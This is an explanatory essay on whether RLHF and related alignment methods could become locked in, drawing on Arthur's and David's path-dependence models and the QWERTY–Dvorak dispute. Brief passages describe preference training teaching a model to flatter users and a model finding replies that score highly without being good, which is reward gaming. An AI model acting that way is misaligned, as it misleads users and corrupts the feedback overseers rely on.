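# Could today's AI alignment methods become locked in even if better ones exist?

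## What it would mean for an alignment method to be locked in

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and keep to the limits its developers intend. The leading AI companies do this mainly by training a model further after it has learned to produce fluent text. People or other models rate its outputs, sometimes against written principles, and the developers adjust the model to produce more outputs like the highest-rated ones. The best-known technique of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

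Economists call a method locked in when it stays in use because of its past adoption, even if a rival would be better once equally developed. Typewriter keyboards and railway gauges are the usual examples, though economists still dispute some of them. Training-based alignment could similarly stay dominant because it is already dominant, whether or not it is the best way to make AI systems safe.

### How developers align a model

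A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train it on a mass of general data to learn the statistical patterns there. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a model that receives "Once upon a" will probably continue with "time". The same mechanism lets a model write essays and computer code. It also lets a model produce a recipe for anthrax if that is the most likely continuation of what the user typed, which alignment is supposed to prevent.

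Post-training, the stages after pretraining, does more than make a model safe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Companies therefore have reasons to invest in post-training that have little to do with safety.

An invented example shows what each stage contributes. A user types: "I'm putting all my savings into my brother's restaurant. Good idea, right?"

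After pretraining alone, a model treats a user's question about investing in a restaurant as text to extend. It may well add another sentence in the user's voice, about the menu or the rent, because messages like this on the web often continue. So developers next train the model on example answers. For the restaurant question, someone writes a good reply that points out the risk of staking everything on a single business and asks how much the user could afford to lose. After training on many thousands of such pairs, the model has learned to answer questions.

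Then comes the feedback. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the common pattern: human annotators rank the model's outputs, and developers train a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a second model whose only job is to predict how a judge would rate an output. Suppose the main model writes two replies to the restaurant question, a candid one (A) and a congratulatory one (B), and the annotator prefers A. The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) and r(B), and the standard formula turns the gap between the scores into a predicted choice:

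P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is about 82%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices across all the comparisons.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the main model writes new replies to this prompt and many others. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring replies more probable. Because the reward model scores only complete replies, the main model must learn to choose early words that lead to a high reward at the end, as *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) puts it. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the drift,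 where β sets how heavily drift counts. Without such a restraint, the main model tends to find replies that score well but would not impress a person.

Several variants change who or what judges the replies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares replies against written principles. If a principle favoured honesty over agreeableness, the model would pick the candid reply about the restaurant without an annotator's involvement. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward.

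The procedure can reinforce preferences that make a system worse. If the annotators in the example had preferred to hear congratulations, the reward model would have learned to score flattery highly, and reinforcement learning would have trained the system to flatter. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations and not to their flaws, observes that laboratories treat this sycophancy as a defect after their own comparisons have produced it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes a second problem, which is that people may want to reward a system's statement only if it is true but be unable to tell whether it is, and that this gets worse as systems come to know more than their judges.

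### Path dependence and local optima

Weaknesses like these give people a reason to look for a rival method, but they do not show that anything would prevent its adoption. Economists have more exact terms for such barriers.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines path dependence as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes rather than only on current conditions. Choices that people made for temporary reasons can persist long after those reasons are gone. Lock-in is the extreme case, and the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David built the models that explain how early adoption can cause it.

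A local optimum is a position that no small change improves, although a distant position would be better. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) applies this idea to science as a whole. It gives every possible scientific framework f a score C(f), where lower is better, based on what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with and how much it obscures. In this account, scientists move step by step in whichever direction lowers the score. They are trapped when the slope of C at their present framework is close to zero but C(present framework) is still greater than C(best framework).

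In alignment, a laboratory might try one small change after another to its reward model or its written principles and find that none helps much. It would learn how small changes affect its current method, but nothing about methods that work differently. The inequality is the harder half of the definition to establish. Mabrok thinks it "almost certainly" true that science could have done better with the same effort, but nobody can measure how much was lost by not developing a particular framework, and the same goes for an alignment method that exists only as a proposal.

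The economists who have pressed this kind of doubt hardest are Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, who sorted claims of path dependence into degrees:

- In the first degree, history matters but does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one day and goes on doing so for life, when the right would have been no better.
- In the second degree, people choose sensibly on what they know, and later learn that another path would have been better. The result is regrettable and costly to change, but nobody made an avoidable mistake.
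- In the third degree the mistake is avoidable. A feasible and better arrangement exists, or existed at the time of choice, people could know that it is worth its cost, and they still do not get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that cases of the first two degrees are very common. They think the third is rare, because people who can see a gain have a motive to find a way to capture it.

### Three conditions

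These distinctions suggest what somebody must show before saying that an alignment method is locked in and that this is a problem:

1. A better method exists, or people could develop one.
2. The incumbent's past adoption is what keeps the rival out.
3. Changing to the rival would be worth the cost.

Showing that the current alignment method has flaws does not show that a better one exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that RLHF and Constitutional AI share structural weaknesses that become harder to address as systems grow more capable and autonomous, but it also says that its research programme has not proved that the current approach cannot work. Even a proof would not show that another method works better. It would be unfair, though, to compare a rival as it stands today with a method that companies have spent years developing. A fair comparison would be between the two methods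 at equal levels of development, which would be hard to carry out.

The condition about past adoption is causal, but RLHF also has attractions that don't depend on its history. It makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that companies want both for reasons apart from catastrophic risk. *Position* considers a stronger version of this point as an objection to its own proposal: AI products have to respond to what users expect, which drives companies to train on preferences. If that were the full explanation, a new company with no code, data or staff of its own would also choose RLHF, because of demand rather than past adoption. *Position* replies that an annotation procedure can be commercially convenient even when the models it produces are not, and that sycophancy and lost trust might eventually put enough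 pressure on companies to change methods.

Imagining a newcomer is a helpful but imperfect test. A real newcomer would download others' software, read their papers and hire their former employees. It could choose RLHF because of what the whole field has already invested in the method, even though the company itself had invested nothing.

Liebowitz and Margolis insist on counting the full cost of switching methods, including the difficulty of getting many people to move together. If a new method would bring a benefit worth 100 but switching would cost 150, keeping the old one is the sensible choice. Not every economist makes this comparison part of the definition of lock-in. Puffert reports that David and Arthur use the word for a stable outcome which, if inefficient, cannot be remedied, so for them a case may count as lock-in precisely when switching is not worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis's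 stricter test is more useful for deciding what laboratories or governments should do, but its result depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. They use the total benefit to society. A laboratory that pays for the switch itself, while much of the gain in safety goes to outsiders, can rationally refuse a change that would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

A method's popularity doesn't show that any of these conditions hold. If nine of ten laboratories use method A and one uses method B, A may simply be better, or the two may be equally good and A came first. B might be better but cost more to adopt than it would bring in. Or B might be better and well worth adopting, but each laboratory using A is waiting for the others to switch first. All the conditions hold only in this last case.

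### Three levels at which lock-in could occur

"Today's alignment methods" can mean things of very different size, and the answer may depend on which is in question.

The smallest thing that could be locked in is a single algorithm, such as the rule that turns rewards into changes in a model's weights. Turnover among these algorithms has been quick. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the original combination of RLHF with a rule called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) dominated for about 18 months. It identifies DPO (direct preference optimisation) as the dominant method for open-source models in 2023 and 2024, and estimates that this dominance lasted about 12 months.

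The reward-and-feedback pipeline is broader than the algorithm. A laboratory collects judgments of a model's outputs, turns them into a training signal, and adjusts the model to score well on it. The laboratory can replace PPO with another algorithm without changing this pipeline, and it can keep most of the pipeline while replacing human annotators with a model that applies written principles. DPO is harder to classify because it drops the separate reward model and trains directly on comparisons between outputs. But it still needs those comparisons, so adopting it is a much smaller change than abandoning preference data.

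The broadest thing that could become locked in is the practice of aligning models by training them. Moving away from it would mean getting safe behaviour mainly from something other than adjusting the weights, such as a different system design or outside controls on what the system can do.

Evidence about lock-in at one level is a poor guide to lock-in at another. Algorithms would be replaced rapidly in a field with no lock-in, but also in a field caught in Mabrok's trap, where researchers improve the details quickly because those are within their reach. Changing an algorithm is also easier than changing the whole approach. A new algorithm may need some new code and a round of experiments, whereas giving up training as the main way to align models would leave much of a laboratory's data, software and expertise unused.

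Writers on AI often also use "lock-in" to mean the permanent entrenchment of particular values in society, which none of these levels concerns. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* discusses the idea that transformative AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. The entrenchment of an alignment method is a much more modest outcome, and either can happen without the other. A company could rewrite its principles and train its next model on them with the same pipeline, which would change the values but keep the method. A regime could also use any effective method, old or new, to make its own values permanent.

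### Early statements of the worry

Both meanings were still mixed together in 2018, when Garfinkel gave a talk to effective altruists called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Garfinkel listed lock-in among the reasons people give for working on AI, since some decisions about the governance or design of AI systems might persist as the design of the US Constitution has. Garfinkel was not much persuaded, because few examples last for centuries, people can rarely tell in advance what would be good to fix in place, and truly irreversible decisions about AI seemed unlikely any time soon.

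In response to the talk, someone asked on a forum for alignment researchers for concrete examples of lock-in in AI research, and gave two. The first was the programming language Python, which had become standard in machine learning although stricter languages catch more errors. The second, closer to alignment, was the usual practice in reinforcement learning of writing the reward by hand. Researchers might keep patching hand-written rewards out of habit, and because good software libraries and textbook chapters made this easier, while safer techniques stayed unfamiliar and hard to start using. One such technique was reward modelling, in which a system learns the reward from human judgments.

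The post called its own example weak, because researchers would flock to reward modelling if the AI laboratory DeepMind showed unambiguously that it was superior. Later events support this doubt, since learned reward models became a central part of RLHF and reward modelling is now the established method. But an unambiguous demonstration requires someone to develop a rival method far enough to show that it is better, and the field to agree on what would count as showing that. A reply to the post said that AI safety could easily have taken a different shape, because it was a young field with little clear feedback to steer it, whereas AI research in general would probably have arrived at deep learning anyway. In November 2022 Maas, a researcher in AI governance, added another answer, the "hardware lottery", which is Sara Hooker's name for the way a research idea can win because it suits the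 available computers.

More recent authors write about lock-in with less hesitation, though usually in something broader than alignment methods. Mabrok writes about science in general. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes forecasts that leave society out, and includes path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that could redirect the development of AI. Bengio and colleagues write that governments risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act on AI too early, but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

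## How early adoption can fix an inferior technology in place

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out a simple model in which past adoption can keep a better rival out, even when people choose freely and sensibly. Most of the later dispute, chiefly with Liebowitz and Margolis, is about how often the real world resembles this model.

Economists had usually assumed that a technology's advantage shrinks as its use grows. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. Once engineers have dammed the best sites, each further dam costs more, so hydropower and oil share the market. Many other technologies improve with use, because engineers learn from it and build better versions. The economist Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that if several firms with this kind of advantage competed, one would take the whole market, but he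 could not determine which. Arthur proposed treating the early choices as random events and calculating where they lead. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In Arthur's model a large number of people use an outdated machine. Each machine wears out at its own time, and its owner must then choose technology A or technology B and keep it. Nobody owns or promotes either one. Half of the adopters, the R-type, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-type, have a natural preference for B. Everyone also benefits from earlier adoptions, because use improves a technology. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

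| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The natural preferences mean that a_R > b_R and b_S > a_S. The numbers r and s are what each earlier adoption adds to the payoff.

At first everyone follows their own preference. An S-type adopter gives up B when A pays more even to them:

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

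which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

S-type adopters switch to A when A's lead exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by their gain per adoption. Likewise, R-type adopters switch to B when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r. Once either technology's lead passes its threshold, both types choose that technology. Each new adoption then widens the lead, so later adopters have no reason to choose the other.

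In Puffert's numerical example, before anyone has adopted either technology, each type of adopter gets a payoff of 10 from its favourite and 8 from the other, a difference of 2. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff, so the threshold is a lead of 2 / 0.1 = 20 adoptions. If 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B, an S-type adopter, who prefers B, would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 6 = 16 from B, and is indifferent. After one more adoption of A, S-types choose A too, and so does every later adopter.

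Only the order of arrival determines whether A or B gets that far ahead. Each R-type who arrives adds one to A's lead and each S-type takes one away, and the two are equally likely. A's lead is therefore a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. The thresholds at +20 and −20 are absorbing barriers, which means the walk never comes back once it reaches one.

A walk of this kind takes b² steps on average to reach a barrier b steps away on either side, so with barriers at 20, lock-in comes after about 400 adoptions on average. (If the lead must exceed 20, the barrier is at 21 and the average is 441.) If lock-in came after exactly 400 adoptions, the count would be 210 to 190. Every later adopter would make the same choice, although the contest would look even at that point.

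If A leads by x before then, its chance of winning is (20 + x) / 40. That is 50% at the start, 62.5% with a lead of 5 and 75% with a lead of 10, so a short early run of R-type arrivals can raise A's chance considerably.

How much it matters depends on how evenly adopters are divided. A technical appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, covers the case where the two types are not equally common. If a share p of adopters is R-type and both barriers are 20 away, A wins with probability

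1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^20)

A technology that 55% of adopters prefer wins about 98% of the time, because the minority's technology would need a lead of 20 adoptions to lock in. If each adoption adds 0.5 to the payoff instead of 0.1, the required lead falls to 4, and an evenly divided population locks in after only 16 adoptions on average. The technology that 55% prefer then wins only about 69% of the time. Chance therefore has the most influence when each adoption adds a lot to the payoff and lock-in happens quickly.

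### A better technology that nobody starts

In the first example, neither technology is better for everyone. Half the adopters may regret the winner, but the other half would have regretted its rival just as much. In a second example of Arthur's, which Puffert also reproduces, the adopters are all alike and all end up with the worse technology. The payoff from choosing A is 10 + 0.1n and the payoff from choosing B is 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already chosen that technology. B's payoff starts lower but grows three times as fast with each adopter.

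| Number of adopters, if all choose the same | Payoff to the last one: A | Payoff to the last one: B | Total payoff: A | Total payoff: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 31 | 13 | 13 | 356.5 | 263.5 |
| 61 | 16 | 22 | 793 | 793 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 33.7 | 1,495 | 1,885 |

After 30 adoptions, the next adopter of B would do as well as the next adopter of A, and later adopters of B would do better than later adopters of A. The totals are equal at 61 adopters, and B's is higher after that.

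None of this happens, because the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, and after 100 people have chosen A, the next compares 20 with 4. B is never the better choice for the person choosing, so nobody does the early work that would make it good.

Chance plays no part in this example because, as Liebowitz and Margolis note, A wins whatever order people arrive in. But chance can also lead to a wasteful outcome, as a small change to the first example shows. If the R-type's preference for A is worth 3 while the S-type's preference for B is still worth 2, A is the better standard for the population as a whole. A locks in with a lead of 20 and B with a lead of 30, so A is more likely to win, but B still wins 40% of the time.

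### Four properties of the outcome

Arthur identified four properties of such contests and introduced them with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first drivers choose different sides, then one side happens to attract more drivers, and soon everyone uses it.

The outcome may be inefficient, even though every adopter made the best choice available at the time. On the island, the side that prevails may not be the better one.

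Adoption may also become inflexible, meaning that a small tax or subsidy no longer has any effect. In Puffert's first example, if a government pays 1 from the beginning to everyone who chooses B, A needs a lead of 30 to lock in and B needs only 10, which raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Once A has a lead of 100, however, even an S-type adopter gets 8 more from A than from B, so the same payment changes nobody's choice. Arthur concluded that timing is decisive under increasing returns and matters little otherwise. A subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may also drive out the winning one, so a government that wants to keep both has very little room for error.

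Even someone who knows every preference and payoff cannot predict which technology will take the whole market. They can only work out that one of them will, and the odds for each.

Lastly, the process is non-ergodic, which means that early events don't necessarily average out, and different sequences of them can lead to different final shares. Arthur calls the deciding events "historical small events" and defines them as those outside the observer's knowledge. In the model, they are the times at which people's old machines wear out. A sensible purchase can also be a small event, so the outcome doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake.

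These properties belong to increasing returns in particular:

| If adoption makes a technology | Efficient? | Flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less attractive (diminishing returns) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| neither more nor less attractive (constant returns) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| more attractive (increasing returns) | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | No |

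With diminishing returns, a lead for A eventually drives R-type adopters to B. This shrinks A's lead, and the market splits evenly. Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* credits Arthur with showing that the old belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under some types of returns.

But increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur observed that both technologies can survive if learning runs out and their payoffs level off. In the first example, suppose that a technology stops improving after 15 adoptions. The most it can gain is 1.5, which never outweighs a preference worth 2, so each type of adopter always chooses the technology it prefers. Using a later growth model in *Localized Technological Change and Path-Dependent Growth*, Bassanini found that history stops determining the long-run path if adopters differ enough in their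 technological capabilities, or if one technology has much more room for improvement than the others. Bassanini adds that the second condition hardly holds when there are many young technologies.

### David's three conditions

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the history of the typewriter keyboard to argue that three features of typing combined to lock in one layout.

"Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (David, 1985) attributes the QWERTY keyboard's lock-in to three causes. The first was technical interrelatedness, the need for the parts of a system to fit each other. A typist's training is useful only on a machine with the same layout, and an office that buys a machine needs typists who know it. The second was economies of scale across the whole system, David's form of increasing returns. As more offices bought a layout, more typists learned it, and running that kind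 of machine became cheaper for every office. The third was the "quasi-irreversibility" of investment. Retraining typists was expensive, and nobody could recover the cost of their original training.

Puffert explains why interrelatedness, increasing returns and irreversible investment hold a technology in place more firmly together than separately. Durable equipment alone keeps people using an old technique only until the equipment wears out. But if the parts of a system wear out at different times, as railway track and wheels do, each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use, so the standard lasts longer than any piece of equipment built to it. Interrelatedness and increasing returns make gradual change impractical. A sudden change is expensive because the investment is irreversible, and somebody has to persuade many separate people to switch at the same time.

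The part of a system that is hardest to convert tends to set the standard for the rest. David points out that retraining typists was becoming more expensive while altering typewriters was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists.

David compares the process to drawing balls of two colours from an urn. You draw one ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour, which makes that colour slightly more likely on the next draw. In the simplest version, each colour's share settles at a value that nobody could have known at the start, and both colours remain. If the advantage of being ahead is strong enough and has no limit, one colour's share approaches 100%, which is a monopoly. The outcome depends on the history of draws in both versions.

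Adopters in Arthur's model gain only from choices already made, but a typist also gains from the machines that offices will buy next year, and so has to guess what other people will do. David noted that a system could therefore win merely because buyers expected it to. Arthur likewise warned in the abstract of his 1989 article that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

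### The objection from foresight and ownership

Liebowitz and Margolis criticized the second example, in which nobody adopts B, by asking what the adopters are supposed to know. If adopters can see the whole payoff table, or even its general trend, they will realize that they would do better to let others go first. Everyone would then wait, and nobody would adopt A either. Arthur rules this out by assuming that people's old machines break down, so they have to choose.

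Some technologies get started despite the incentive to wait, and Liebowitz and Margolis explain this by ownership. They imagine A and B as two towns where firms prosper more when many others are already there. Someone who owns the land in town B can charge the first firms very low rents, or even pay them to come, and recover the money from the rents of those who arrive later. Someone who holds a patent or copyright on a technology, or controls a vital component of it, can likewise subsidize early adopters and recover the money from later ones.

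The payoffs in the second example show how well this could work. The first adopter of B loses 6 by comparison with A, so B's owner must pay at least 6 to attract them. The second adopter needs 5.7, and so on down to nothing at the twenty-first. The whole subsidy comes to 63. From then on B is worth more than the 10 that A would pay its first adopter, and by the hundredth adopter the owner could have charged up to 948 for the difference. A's owner, if there were one, could fight back with subsidies, but the first hundred adopters gain 1,885 in total from B and only 1,495 from A, so B's owner could afford to outbid. (Liebowitz and Margolis, who count in steps of ten, print 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B. The latter should be 1,750, which leaves their conclusion intact.)

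Getting B adopted costs more the longer its owner waits. If 100 people have already chosen A, the next adopter gets a payoff of 20 from A, and B's owner has to spend about 435 subsidizing the first 54 adopters of B before it can attract people without help. The investment could still be worthwhile if many more people have yet to adopt either technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable mistakes, their third degree of path dependence, are common because of arguments like this. The two examples show where each degree would apply.

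In Puffert's first example, either outcome gives the population the same total benefit, so its dependence on history is first-degree. The second example is second-degree if no one could have known how fast B would improve. It is third-degree only if someone knew, or could have found out, and no one used a feasible way to get B started. That requires adopters who consider only their own next payoff, and a better-informed person who fails to make money from the difference. Liebowitz and Margolis consider these conditions very restrictive.

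They also distrust claims about what a rejected technology might have become. Petrol cars gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, but Arthur had suggested that steam cars might have turned out better if engineers had developed them as fully. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the same claim about electric cars and reply that nobody can refute it, because nobody knows what a century of research on batteries would have produced. They are right that the mere possibility proves little. Still, the second example describes exactly this situation, in which nobody has developed the better technology, and refusing to consider such cases would make that kind of lock-in undetectable by definition.

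### Replies about what people can foresee

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, called third-degree path dependence incoherent. The term describes people who stay where they are even though they all know that they would gain from a change, after accounting for every cost of arranging it. Rational people would have no reason to stay. In David's opinion, Liebowitz and Margolis had therefore defined lock-in so narrowly that it could hardly occur, and then reported that it was rare.

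David describes lock-in as a system's entry into a trapping region, which it leaves only when something outside it changes. Microwave transmission brought such a change to the regulation of American telephones from the 1950s on. The outcome a system is locked into may be the best one possible, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets. David adds in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, although the two can have common causes.

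A test of whether switching is worthwhile today can also miss losses that people could have avoided earlier. If a switch worth 100 would cost 150, staying put is correct. But if a short initial delay costing 10 would have revealed the better method, people could have avoided most of the loss. Liebowitz and Margolis ask what people could have known, while David focuses on how much they try to find out before they commit. He thinks governments would often do better to keep options open and improve information than to pick winners.

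In Robin Cowan's 1991 model, nobody knows which of two technologies is better, and each trial of one improves it and reveals something about its merits. Individual adopters have little reason to try the less promising technology for the benefit of those who come later, whereas a planner would count that benefit and experiment more. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves classify this as a third-degree case, since the planner could in principle correct the error. Their objection is therefore weakest where people produce too little knowledge because they can't sell it, even though everyone could use it.

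Another reply to the objection is that people may not usually have the foresight it assumes. Arrow (1994), in *Foreword to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, stressed that learning by doing and random events are central to Arthur's approach. Puffert also quotes Arrow as saying that the approach applies where expectations rest on limited information. In the second example, Puffert concludes, adopters and suppliers may both expect A to keep giving higher returns, in which case no supplier sees a reason to subsidise B.

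An inferior technology can become locked in without anyone being foolish. David thinks the pioneers in the well-known cases mostly acted deliberately and for profit, but paid little attention to the larger system that others would build around their work. For example, the engineers who hurried to produce IBM's personal computer did not consider how much memory people would need to run several large programs at once.

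Later users work around such decisions with patches, special teams and retraining. David argues that spectacular examples are hard to find partly because people who see a mistake becoming serious do something about it. Their repairs look like progress, although some of this work is needed only because of the original choice.

Ownership has limits too. Arthur considered giving early developers a right to compensation from later users. If the right covers only one exact version of a technology, latecomers can easily get around it, so an owner who can profit from a particular machine may be unable to profit from the general idea behind it. A right that covers a whole approach, such as steam propulsion, discourages others from exploring that approach.

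Foresight can also fail when adopters benefit from each other's later choices. Imagine that in the second example everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually choose the same technology, and that a hundred people can all see the table. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that they would choose B. Everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, but so is everyone choosing A. A person who expects the other ninety-nine to choose A would get about 20 by joining them and about 4 by choosing B alone. Even people who know that B is better for the group need some reason to believe that the others will choose it. An owner's advertising or a public commitment might give them that reason.

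The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts. Nobody disputes that an inferior technology can persist when a better rival has no owner and its merits are unknown. Arthur, David, and Liebowitz and Margolis all say that only evidence can settle how common this is. In a later encyclopedia article, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but acknowledged that less is known outside markets. That leaves open the case of methods that spread through published research, without anyone charging for them.

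### What to check before applying the model

The model's conclusions depend on assumptions that Arthur chose for simplicity. Anyone who applies it, whether to AI companies or to farmers, needs to check at least these:

- There are many adopters and each of them is small. A single organisation that expected to make all hundred choices in the second example would take B from the start, because it would collect the whole 1,885 itself.
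- Neither technology has a sponsor, that is, an owner who could pay early adopters and profit later. If only the inferior one has a sponsor, lock-in becomes more likely.
- Adopters look at what each technology pays now and do not try to predict how it will improve or what others will choose. Foresight can rescue the better technology, or speed up lock-in if everyone expects the leader to win.
- Adopters cannot wait. If they can, some may hold back until others have borne the cost of early development.
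- Each adopter chooses once and uses only one technology. An organisation that can run a small trial of B while relying on A is in a different position.
- Returns keep rising with adoption. If improvements dry up early, or if adopters' needs differ widely enough, both technologies can last.
- Experience with one technology does not improve the other. In the second example, if every adoption of A also added 0.2 to the payoff from B, B would overtake A after 60 adoptions, although nobody had yet chosen it.

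## Keyboards, video recorders and laboratory tests of lock-in

Economists have argued about lock-in mostly using one example, the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David used it to introduce path dependence to a wide audience, and Liebowitz and Margolis made their reputation as critics by disputing his account. Videocassette recorders are the second most common example. Since 2009, economists have also tried to produce lock-in among volunteers in the laboratory.

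### How QWERTY spread

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a "Type Writer" in October 1867. Its metal bars struck the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the result. When a bar stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist didn't find out until lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years working on the machine's defects and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production and finished the layout.

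The typewriter cost $125 and sold poorly. David estimates that Americans owned not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors were finding ways to avoid jams without Sholes's layout. Lucien Crandall put the type on a revolving sleeve, and the Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters came with an "Ideal" keyboard. The letters in its home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s manufacturers were settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the mechanical reason for it. Between 1895 and 1905 even the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it.

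David explains QWERTY's dominance by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s. Typists had hunted for each key with a few fingers, but now they memorized the keyboard, and the first touch-typing teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. Businesses bought most of the typewriters but had little reason to pay for lessons, because a trained typist could take the skill to another employer. So typists chose their own training and offices bought machines to match, which set off the increasing returns in David's model. QWERTY's early lead was very small, but David thinks it may have been enough once people expected QWERTY to win.

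David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His conclusion combines a claim about how QWERTY won with a claim that another keyboard was better, and the two need different evidence.

### Whether the Dvorak keyboard is better

The keyboard usually proposed as the right system is the one that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in 1936. It puts the vowels under the left hand and the consonants that most often accompany them under the right. Parkinson (1972), in an article that Shipman reproduces, explained that typists therefore alternate hands in most syllables, which keeps their rhythm even. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that typists' extra speed would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

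Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again, for a general audience, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They had trouble finding the Navy report, which several national libraries lacked, and eventually found a copy at Dvorak International, an organization based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

In the 1944 Navy test, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words per minute, took further training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

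The comparison was unfair. The Dvorak group typed below the Navy's standard of competence at the start but had above-average dexterity, so they would probably have improved a lot on any keyboard. The report does not explain how the typists were chosen, or whether the QWERTY group also had newly overhauled machines. The experimenters also measured the two groups differently. Three people in the QWERTY group scored zero on their first test, so the experimenters compared the average of that group's first four tests with the average of its last four. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. Averaging was a reasonable way to deal with the zeros, but it hides any progress within the first and last four tests, and they applied it only to the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut that group's measured gain by almost half.

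Dvorak, who stood to profit from the test, also ran it, as Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported. Dvorak was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. The foreword to the test report mentions two earlier trials but describes them as not "truly fair tests".

Strong ran the next important test in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which was considering whether federal offices should change keyboards. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training on Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill trained on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong advised the government to pay for more QWERTY training rather than switch to Dvorak.

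Two smaller studies also found that retraining took much longer to pay off than the Navy report suggested:

| Test | Training on Dvorak | Speed afterwards | QWERTY group for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% above starting speed | Yes, but measured differently |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Over 100 hours | Equal to old speed | Yes, in the second phase |
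| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% above old speed | No |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of old speed | No |

Strong's test had only ten people per group, and critics have accused it of favouring QWERTY. Strong also asked a narrower question than people often suppose: whether an employer should retrain typists who already know QWERTY. Those typists had years of habit to overcome that a beginner in 1890 did not, so the test does not show which keyboard the industry should have chosen.

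It does show why an employer would not switch now. Suppose that, contrary to Strong's result, retraining makes a typist 5% faster but takes 100 hours, during which the typist does no useful work. Making up the lost work would take 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work. A 10% gain would halve that. But if the Navy's ten-day figure were right, an employer would profit even if the typist left after a month. Liebowitz and Margolis put the implied return at 2,200% a year and doubt that every large typing pool in the country would have passed it up.

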